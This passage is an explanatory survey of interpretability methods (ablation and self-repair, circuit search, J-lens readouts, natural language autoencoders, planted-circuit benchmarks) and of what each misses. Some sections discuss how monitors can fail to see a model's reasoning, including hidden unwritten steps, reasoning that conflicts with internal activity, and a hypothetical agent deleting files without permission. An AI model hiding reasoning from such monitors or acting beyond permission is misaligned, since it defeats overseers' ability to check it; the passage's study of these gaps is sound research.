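If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later heads across several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Average self-repair is therefore a poor guide to the amount in a single decision.

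Layer normalisation causes part of this self-repair without involving any other route. It divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5 of that, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling could account for 30% of self-repair.

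A part that counteracts a head can also look like a backup for it. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to an answer's score, and a later part always subtracts half of whatever that head adds. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.0. A backup seems to have made up half of the loss, but no other part has taken over the head's work. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from this kind of opposition, which is already present in the undamaged model.

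Parts of a model seem to oppose each other often during normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

Backup responses and reduced suppression can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, and other heads gradually stopped suppressing the copied answer.

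Researchers still disagree about whether the original backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by how much they mattered, before and after that removal. The chance that a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head (the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) rose from 0.60 to 0.94, as one would expect if the backups take over. However, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) found that the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. It also found that one of the negative heads switched from hurting the right answer to helping it. The two papers measure a head's effect differently, and it is still unclear how much of the missing 95% drop came from backups taking over and how much from negative heads opposing the right answer less.

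A small drop after ablation therefore has several possible explanations. To show that a backup exists, researchers have to remove the suspected backup along with the main route and find that the behaviour then fails.

### Why testing one part at a time misses real causes

Ablation tests whether the output would have been different without a part. Philosophers have long known that this kind of test can misidentify causes, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two of the problems they found to interpretability.

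In overdetermination, several causes are each sufficient. Ablating any one of them has no effect, so a search that tests parts one at a time will systematically miss them. Preemption is similar, but one cause acts first and another would have acted in its place. If two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, the first throw was the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. Similarly, suppose the file-deleting agent copied the wrong folder name from its note at token 8,000, but a later summary contained the same wrong name. Without the note, the agent would have copied the name from the summary, so removing the note would not change the name it used, even though the note was the real source.

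The other problem is non-transitivity, meaning that A can cause B and B can cause C without C depending on A. *Skill Path* (2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

An early head might raise the score for deleting a file by 2.0 and also activate a safety check that lowers it by 2.0. Ablating the head has no net effect, so the head looks irrelevant. If researchers hold the safety check at its original activity while they ablate the head, the score falls by 2.0. Researchers therefore need to test each connection along a route separately, as well as the first component's effect on the final output.

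For overdetermination, the remedy is to remove parts in combination and compare the results:

*interaction = drop from removing both − (drop from removing A + drop from removing B)*

If either route is sufficient on its own, removing one causes no drop and removing both causes a drop of 1, so the interaction is 1. If both parts are necessary, removing either one causes a drop of 1 and removing both still causes a drop of only 1, so the interaction is −1. The interaction is 0 if the two contributions add up.

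*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) applied a related analysis to ten heads from the indirect-object circuit. Three heads, two of them name movers, showed almost no effect when ablated alone but were important when ablated in pairs. The two classes of heads that could best replace each other were the duplicate token and induction heads, which fits Wang and colleagues' account that both send the same signal.

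Testing every pair of attention heads is practical in a small model such as GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads and therefore 10,296 pairs. But if a behaviour has three routes, each sufficient on its own, removing any two still leaves one, so no pair will show an effect.

### Finding alternatives by restoring parts

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) avoid testing every combination by running the experiment in both directions. Noising starts with the normal prompt and replaces one part's activity with its activity on an altered prompt. Denoising starts with the altered prompt and restores one part's normal activity. For the sentence about Mary and John, the altered prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice".

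Chen and colleagues describe connections into the same part as forming three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate adds them up. With two inputs, the experiments give these results:

| Gate | Replace one input (noising) | Restore one input (denoising) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output lost | No effect |
| OR | No effect | Output restored |
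| ADDER | Output falls | Output rises |

Two routes form an OR gate when either one is enough to produce the answer. Noising one route misses it because the other still works, while denoising finds each route because restoring it alone brings the answer back. Connections that only denoising finds are therefore candidates for parallel or backup routes. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and connections that both find belong to ADDER gates.

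Most circuit searches use noising alone. Chen and colleagues added denoising to three of them, ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, the last of which learns which connections to keep. They tested all three on GPT-2 Small with the indirect-object task and two other tasks, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. At the same size, circuits found with both noising and denoising were about as faithful as those found with noising alone, but removing them from the full model did more damage. The improvement was largest for EAP. Chen and colleagues report that EAP finds no OR connections when it uses only noising.

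They also checked the labels by removing one or two connections into the same part. Removing one connection had little effect at OR gates, but at AND gates it did about as much damage as removing two. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several name movers, while AND gates tended to join heads with different roles.

The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between each pair of circuits. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the indirect-object task, adding denoising lowered that count by an average of 127 for ACDC and 510 for Edge Pruning. Some of the disagreement between runs therefore seems to come from choosing arbitrarily among interchangeable routes.

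The labels still depend on how many connections noising and denoising each keep. If noising keeps many more, some ADDER connections will be mislabeled as AND, so Chen and colleagues matched the two numbers. The scheme also leaves out other gates, such as exclusive OR (XOR), which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the whole circuit and checking how much the full model's performance drops, which is quicker than trying many choices of K. However, a circuit can pass this test while lacking necessary steps. If a behaviour depends on both A and B, removing A alone destroys it, so a circuit containing only A would look complete. Researchers therefore also need a faithfulness test, which this circuit would fail.

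Wu and Barez had a similar problem with circuits for single exam questions. They removed each circuit and scored the rest of the model. It did poorly whichever search method had found the circuit, even when the circuit was not very faithful. This poor performance may mean that the circuit was essential, or only that neither part of the model works without the other.

### When several circuits pass the same tests

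Parallel routes are one reason why two searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations can fit a network's behaviour, using networks small enough to check every circuit. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 different circuits that each gave the right answer on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations, which assigned logical operations to its neurons in different ways.

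The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways to compute XOR and looking for places in the network that matched. One method checks whether A or B is on and whether both are on. The other checks for "A but not B" and "B but not A". They found 159 perfect matches between these methods and groups of neurons, including some for each method. In every match, changing the neurons had the effect expected from the method. These explanations can't all be true of the network in the sense researchers usually intend, because they assign different intermediate steps to the same neurons or put the same step in different places.

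As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These circuits only had to give the right answers by themselves, so a completeness test would probably reject many of them. The test would not show which interpretation of a complete circuit is right.

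Experimenters tried to break such ties in 2026, using an XOR network with two neurons in each hidden layer. Two circuits matched the network's output on all four standard inputs. Neither was clearly better when the experimenters added noise to the inputs or used much larger ones, such as 10 instead of 1. One did slightly better when they changed the activity of neurons inside the circuits. When they pushed neurons outside the circuits far beyond their normal range, both circuits stopped predicting the network's output. In a second network, trained with almost no noise, one circuit did better with noisy inputs and another with large ones.

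Larger models can also have parallel routes. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 research that found several interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B, all writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that other researchers have found very different faithful circuits for the same task in large language models, including a tiny one in which no single connection was indispensable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" for cases where two faithful circuits share few connections.

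Circuits can also differ because the prompts differ. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated this from variation caused by the search. They drew four batches of 1,000 prompts from the same set and compared the resulting circuits. With a new scoring method, CEAP, the circuits were at least as similar across batches as with EAP-IG, and often more similar. EAP-IG changes the altered prompt into the normal one in small steps and weights every step equally, while CEAP gives more weight to the steps in which a connection's activity changes most.

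Better scoring did not remove the differences between phrasings. When GPT-2 Small had to match verbs to their subjects, its circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had built to be readable. In sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the overlap does not clearly show that the models used the same method across templates.

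Low overlap alone cannot show that two circuits describe different mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few shared connections may describe the same one. A stronger test is whether each circuit works on the other's prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applied this test to variants of the same task and found that only 43 of 136 pairs of circuits worked in both directions. Changing the form of the task seems more likely to involve a different mechanism than changing only the words, which is all Bayat Makou and colleagues varied. But a failed transfer can also mean that the search missed part of a shared mechanism.

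Some researchers doubt that a unique explanation is necessary. Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the system. The indirect-object circuit supports this view to some extent. Wang and colleagues reasoned that repeating the right name would disrupt a circuit that detects duplicates, so they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day". The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated the other name. An incomplete circuit led to a correct prediction, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without it.

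Whether the pragmatic view is enough depends on the claim. If a reviewer wants to predict how a model will handle similar prompts, any one of several equivalent circuits may be enough. But if a developer says that disabling a circuit will stop a model from deleting files without permission, a second circuit that produces the same behaviour would make that claim false.

### Which removals to try and when to stop

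Researchers should decide in advance how they will measure the behaviour, what score counts as losing it, and which phrasings of the task they will cover. For the file-deleting agent, this might mean that it asks for confirmation in at least 95% of test cases, across ten ways of giving the instruction. They can then test the proposed circuit in this order:

1. Remove the whole circuit from the full model and let everything else respond. As a control, remove random sets of the same size, and check that the model can still do other tasks. If the behaviour survives, another route exists.
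2. Remove each part, each group of parts with the same role, and each pair of groups, from both the circuit and the full model. Then run a greedy search for the set that makes the two differ most. For the indirect-object circuit, that means 26 heads, 7 classes and 21 pairs of classes before the greedy search begins. For a group of ten neurons, it is practical to test all 1,024 subsets.
3. Start from an altered prompt on which the behaviour is absent, and restore parts one at a time. Look outside the circuit too, because an unknown parallel route will not be among the parts already found.
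4. Search the damaged model for a new circuit. If one appears, add it to the explanation, remove both circuits together, and search again.

Researchers should also check any new route in the undamaged model. If it was active there and contributed to the answer, it belongs in the explanation. If it became active only after the removal, they should report it as a backup.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of when to stop looking for backups. The researchers studied how four models distinguish living from non-living things. In each model, they removed the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, then ran the same search on the rest of the model. The best new circuits had a faithfulness close to zero in all four models, so the search found no strong, compact backup.

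That result covers only the routes EAP-IG can find, and gradient-based methods like it can miss routes that substitute for one another. If a behaviour had three sufficient routes, the search might find one and miss the other two because each hides the effect of the other. A second search that uses denoising, or that tests connections directly, would make the result more convincing, though both searches could still miss a backup spread thinly across many parts.

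A good score at one circuit size is not a reason to stop searching either. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 31 connections whose result differed from the model's by 27%. When they allowed more connections, the error rose to about 80 times the model's result before falling again.

Researchers can reasonably stop searching when removing all known routes ends the behaviour on every phrasing, random removals of the same size do not, and two different kinds of search find nothing above the agreed score in what remains. If time runs out and the behaviour survives the removals, they should report that at least one route remains untraced and list the removals they tried.

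## Turning internal activity into words and knowing what the words omit

Ablation can show that a part of a model matters without showing what information the part carries. A readout is a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one point into words. Using one takes much less work than finding a circuit, so a reviewer could apply it to every token of a long agent run. But a readout covers only the activity it can put into words, and a decision may depend on activity it leaves out.

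### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens is the simplest readout. It converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into scores for words, as if the stream had come from the last layer. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers often use different directions for the same concepts, so the result there can be gibberish.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer for general readers, compares the logit lens with the newer Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on a small Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", so the model had to identify the spider before describing it. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

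Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built it in three steps:

1. Run the model on an ordinary text and calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the residual stream at one layer would move each entry of the final stream, at the same token and at all later ones. The resulting matrix is the Jacobian.
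2. Average the Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 texts.
3. To read a new piece of activity, multiply it by the average Jacobian and convert the result into word scores in the usual way.

*J = average of (change in final stream / small change in the stream at this layer)*

*readout = softmax(stored token vectors × normalised(J × activity))*

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves its input unchanged. Averaging separates a direction's general meaning from how the model happens to use it in one text. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in every text, and raises the score of "eight" by 2.0 in only one text out of 100. The average effects are 0.3 and 0.02, so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

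Another readout, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer that best predicts the model's final output. It predicts that output better than the J-lens, but it often misses the intermediate steps. On one question, which the model answered using Mars as an intermediate step, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the network. A reviewer who chose the readout that better predicted the answer would therefore have missed the step through Mars.

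Even a good J-lens readout is only a list of words. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" suggest a line of reasoning, but the list does not show how the model combined them.

### A small share of the activity with a large effect

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these vectors were meaningfully active at a typical token in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They define the J-space as the set of activity patterns that can be made by adding a few of these vectors with positive weights.

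The active vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity beyond what random directions would explain. As *J-Space* notes, this does not mean that they occupy 10% of the model's dimensions or hold 10% of its information. The rest of the activity is a little like the error nodes in an attribution graph, because researchers can measure it but the lens cannot put it into words. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that much of it concerns syntax and bookkeeping.

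To test whether the J-space affects answers, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activity lay along the vectors for two words, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else alone. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. On 50 questions with one unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

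A further experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. The researchers found each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split this average into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. These are the results on 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Expected new answer |
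|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held at its original level | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore also passed through the J-space. A small share of the variance can determine the model's output, as can a small share of a logit.

The J-space also seems to supply the same fact to different computations. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent with China's. But across 16 kinds of question, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They failed most often when the original word was only weakly active, as number words usually were. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that the lens does not match.

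### Which tasks survive without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the J-space's main contents. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left out the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would disrupt reasoning rather than delete the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers, and a control removed activity along random directions instead.

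The heavy version reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero, but had much less effect on the prediction of ordinary text. The results on other tasks were just as uneven:

| Little or no loss, even with heavy ablation | Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
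| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |
| Picking the odd one out | Completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, multi-step questions |

A task's difficulty doesn't determine whether it needs the J-space. Without the J-space, the model could still handle multiple-choice exams but not open trivia questions, perhaps because recognising a printed answer uses less of the J-space than producing one. Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need it "automatic", but admit that they cannot predict whether a new task will need it. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a consequential decision, such as deleting files, uses the J-space.

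### One fact, two routes

The most useful experiment for judging coverage gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language. The researchers exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage:

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
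| Give the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

All five tasks depend on the same fact, but the swap disrupted only the first three. This pattern held across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whichever task the model was doing. So when the model continued the passage, the readout was accurate, but the word it showed did not determine what the model wrote, and a reader could not tell this case from the others by the readout alone.

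The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model might have continued in Spanish by drawing on unchanged J-space activity at the passage's tokens. A second experiment avoids this problem because the swap covered every token.

In that experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue the text, it had to track line length, and it broke its own lines in about the right place. But no numbers appeared in the readout, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. Results were similar across 11 passages.

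A readout can therefore mislead by including a fact that the model is not using for the decision, or by omitting one that it is using. Suppose the file-deleting agent has learned to clear folders at the end of every job. The readout at the delete command might contain "permission", which would suggest that the agent considered whether it was allowed to delete the files, even though the command came from habit. Or the readout might contain nothing about deletion.

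Swapping or removing the word can test the first possibility. If the agent issues the same command after the word "permission" is swapped or removed, its decision probably didn't depend on that word, although a backup route could produce the same result. The second possibility is harder to test because there is no word to remove. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it runs automatically, outside the J-space, and they do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every sophisticated plan.

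### Does the J-space hold all deliberate reasoning?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the brain. According to global workspace theory, people become aware of information when it enters a small store that many otherwise separate processes can use. The comparison matters for coverage because, if models had a single workspace and the lens could read all of it, a reviewer could see every deliberate step.

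Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) examine the comparison in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. The J-space has no dedicated neurons, and it has 25 active vectors, far more than the three or four items that people can usually hold in working memory. A transformer has no feedback loops within a single pass. The paper's first draft had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace.

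Anthropic's team ran new experiments in reply. They mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply to one country or the other. When they gave the model a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two at any single layer. The 25 vectors therefore often represent several aspects of a few ideas. After a list of animals, a single colour word pushed out most of the animals.

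Another experiment, based on a test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested, shows that the same word can have different roles at different layers. The model read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country. Testing only whether the model could still name France would have missed this effect.

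The researchers Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long are less sure that there is a single workspace. In their response, they accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but say that these may work through separate mechanisms. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens selects patterns for their effect on outputs, which may partly explain their wide influence. They found the evidence for shared mechanisms suggestive but inconclusive. If they are right, reading one deliberate step clearly is little evidence that the lens can read the others.

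Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the link with words as an ordinary by-product of training. Many circuits need to use the same direction for each concept, and almost any direction would work. If training nudges them slightly towards the direction that produces the corresponding word, those nudges add up while others cancel out. Nanda still thinks models have a working memory and the J-lens reads it approximately. But on this account, a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads doesn't need the shared direction, so the lens could miss it even if it determined the answer.

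Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for why the swaps worked. The vector for "France" might already contain part of the vector for "Paris", so changing the country would change the capital directly. Gurnee and colleagues had tested this by swapping intermediate concepts and final answers at different layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had the answer.

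That result did not hold up in Nanda's partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer always worked better. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on the much older GPT-2, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens even on the task that should have favoured it. The strongest evidence still comes from Anthropic's own models, which outsiders cannot inspect.

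### Testing a readout for missed steps

The most direct way to find omissions is to use questions whose intermediate steps are already known. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, each with an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted a step as recovered if its word appeared among the top *k* words at any layer:

*recovery rate at k = intermediate steps found among the top k words / all known intermediate steps*

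The J-lens recovered more steps than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-step factual questions and larger on arithmetic and poetry.

This measure makes it easy for the tool to succeed. With *k* set at 10 and 25 layers to read, a match with any of up to 250 entries counts as a success at a single token, though many entries will be repeats. A researcher who knows that the step is "Mars" can search for it, but a reviewer who doesn't know the step has to pick it out of the list and may choose a word that had no effect. A high recovery rate also doesn't show whether the tool can recover kinds of steps that weren't in the test.

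The J-lens has a known weakness with concepts that take more than one token. For a question that depended on photosynthesis, it produced only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens with vectors for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the model's activity just before each word would naturally come next. On 126 questions, the J-lens recovered far fewer intermediate concepts as their names grew longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. However, the template lens sometimes produced the answer instead of the intermediate concept, like the tuned lens, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

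Another gap is in the first third of the network, where J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Nobody knows whether those early layers lack readable concepts or the lens fails to read them. *R-lens* supports the second explanation, at least in part. It changes how errors spread through the Jacobian calculation, and it found relevant concepts that the J-lens had missed entirely.

The J++ lens builds on this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions produce very noisy Jacobians, which spoil a simple average. They sort the activity at each layer into clusters, calculate a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. A filter then removes words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens recovered intermediate steps more reliably than either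 the J-lens or the R-lens. They present the work as preliminary.

Each improvement shows that a blank readout from the earlier tool was weak evidence that a step was absent. But the filtering could remove a step that matters, because a cluster that usually gives poor readouts might occasionally contain one. A reviewer could check for this by running the J-lens and J++ lens on the same tokens and looking at what only one of them finds.

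### Descriptions in full sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activity in ordinary prose. They can express relationships that a list of single words cannot, such as who is deceiving whom. The method uses two models. A verbaliser receives a piece of internal activity and writes a description. A reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original:

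*reconstruction error = (original activity − rebuilt activity)², summed over all entries*

A text with a good score therefore carries a lot of information about the activity, but it may still be incomplete. Suppose the J-space part of some activity accounts for 10% of its variance. A description that let the reconstructor rebuild everything else perfectly would still recover 90% of the variance, even though it left out the part most likely to change the answer.

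A good score also doesn't mean that every statement in the text is true. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the two models train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use invented details. For example, it might learn that the phrase "a courtroom scene" helps it rebuild activity typical of formal language. Training would then reward the verbaliser for writing that phrase about any formal text, including a tax form. The phrase would give the reconstructor real information but mislead a person who took it literally.

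To limit this risk, Gurnee and colleagues first trained a reconstructor to turn phrases into fixed vectors like those of the template lens, then froze it. Next, they trained a second model, the oracle, to choose phrases whose vectors add up to the activity. Because the reconstructor can no longer adapt, the two models are less able to develop a private code. In one test, a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and the oracle's phrases included "this dosage be toxic" before the model had replied.

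The oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's internal activity, after an adjustment that gives each direction similar weight. Gurnee and colleagues say this is considerably less than natural language autoencoders recover. They suspect, but have not shown, that the oracle's phrases contain less invented content. The phrases may also omit more of the model's reasoning, unless the activity they miss has little to do with it.

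A fluent description of the agent's activity is best treated as a hypothesis. If, according to the description, the agent believes the files are duplicates, the reviewer can look for "duplicate" or "copy" with the J-lens, remove the corresponding vectors, and see whether the agent still deletes the files. The reviewer can also give the agent files that are plainly not duplicates and check whether the description changes.

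### What written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning a model writes before its answer also records only part of its decision process, and the J-space experiments help explain when it records more. Sonnet 4.5 solved grade-school maths problems both with written steps and by answering directly, and removing the J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the written text stores intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. A reviewer who reads the written steps for a long problem therefore sees part of the real computation.

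Models can also complete several steps without writing them down. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answered 49 straight away. The J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, and separate tests without the lens found that those layers mattered in the same order. In another experiment, models had to copy an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2 or thinking about a given topic. The result or topic appeared in the readout on a substantial share of trials, and larger models generally did better.

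These experiments measure how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten when asked, not how often it does so in ordinary work. Nanda expects the problem to grow because more capable models can do more in a single pass and may no longer need to write down the most worrying steps. A short explanation from a newer model may therefore cover less of its reasoning than the same explanation from an older one.

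A model can also write reasoning that conflicts with its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option without mentioning any objection. When the researchers started its answer with a factual mistake instead, the model almost always corrected the mistake or stopped.

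Dehaene and Naccache mention a similar mismatch in earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, where a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. The model described a method that would have worked, so checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the account was wrong.

Comparing written reasoning with a readout can reveal conflicts like these, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are biased towards what a model can put into words. If the agent writes that it is removing temporary files, and "temporary" appears in the J-space at the same point, both could still omit an automatic habit of clearing folders.

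## Trying the tool on models whose hidden cause is known

Nobody has a complete list of the agent's habits, so if a readout and the agent's written reasoning both omit a habit of clearing folders, nobody can count the omission. To make omissions countable, researchers plant a cause in a model themselves. They then give the model to a tool, or to people who use the tool, and keep the cause secret until the end. This lets them measure recall, the share of what they planted that the search finds.

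### Networks built around a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so the network's circuit is known with certainty. But most of the weights are zero, which makes the network very different from one that learned from data. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic networks to follow known circuits. Their benchmark, *InterpBench*, contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs for tasks such as reversing a sequence, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

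The researchers first assign each step of the program to a part of the new network, such as an attention head or an MLP layer. Training then reduces three losses:

1. The interchange loss covers the assigned parts. The researchers replace a part's activity with its activity on another input, do the same to the matching step of the program, and compare the two outputs.
2. The strictness loss covers the spare parts, which have no step assigned to them. Replacing a spare part's activity should leave the output correct.
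3. The behaviour loss compares the undisturbed network's output with the correct one.

Without the strictness loss, the network could contain more than the planted circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned part does this perfectly, but one spare part adds x and another subtracts it. The interchange and behaviour losses would both be zero, but the strictness loss would not, because replacing the activity of either spare part changes the output. For 69 of the networks, Gupta and colleagues replaced random groups of spare parts together, since one spare part could otherwise learn to back up another.

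They also checked the 16 networks used in their main tests. Resampling a single spare part's activity almost never changed the output. On one task, however, zero-ablating the typical spare part changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the planted circuits are not entirely true, but it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

### When every named part is right and half are missing

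With a known circuit, researchers can calculate two scores for the connections a search reports:

*precision = planted connections found / all connections reported*

*recall = planted connections found / all planted connections*

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, calculated precision and recall for the same 16 networks. One of these networks labels each word's length as odd or even, using a circuit with two connections. The search method EAP-IG reported one connection, which was correct, so its precision was 1/1 = 1.00 and its recall was 1/2 = 0.50.

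The missing connection belonged to a computation that determined the output. When Gupta and colleagues tested this network, replacing the activity of any part in the circuit changed the output every time, but replacing the activity of any single spare part had no measurable effect. EAP-IG's result did not indicate that half of the circuit was missing.

EAP-IG's results varied widely between tasks:

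| Task | Planted | Found | False | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even word length | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Share of x's so far | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unique words in a text | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Rising, falling or constant numbers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 16 networks have exactly two planted connections. In each of these nine, EAP-IG found one of the two connections and reported no false ones. Across all 16 networks, its average precision was 0.85 and its average recall was 0.49. Missed connections made up 75% of its errors, and the two other methods Yin and colleagues tested had a similar pattern.

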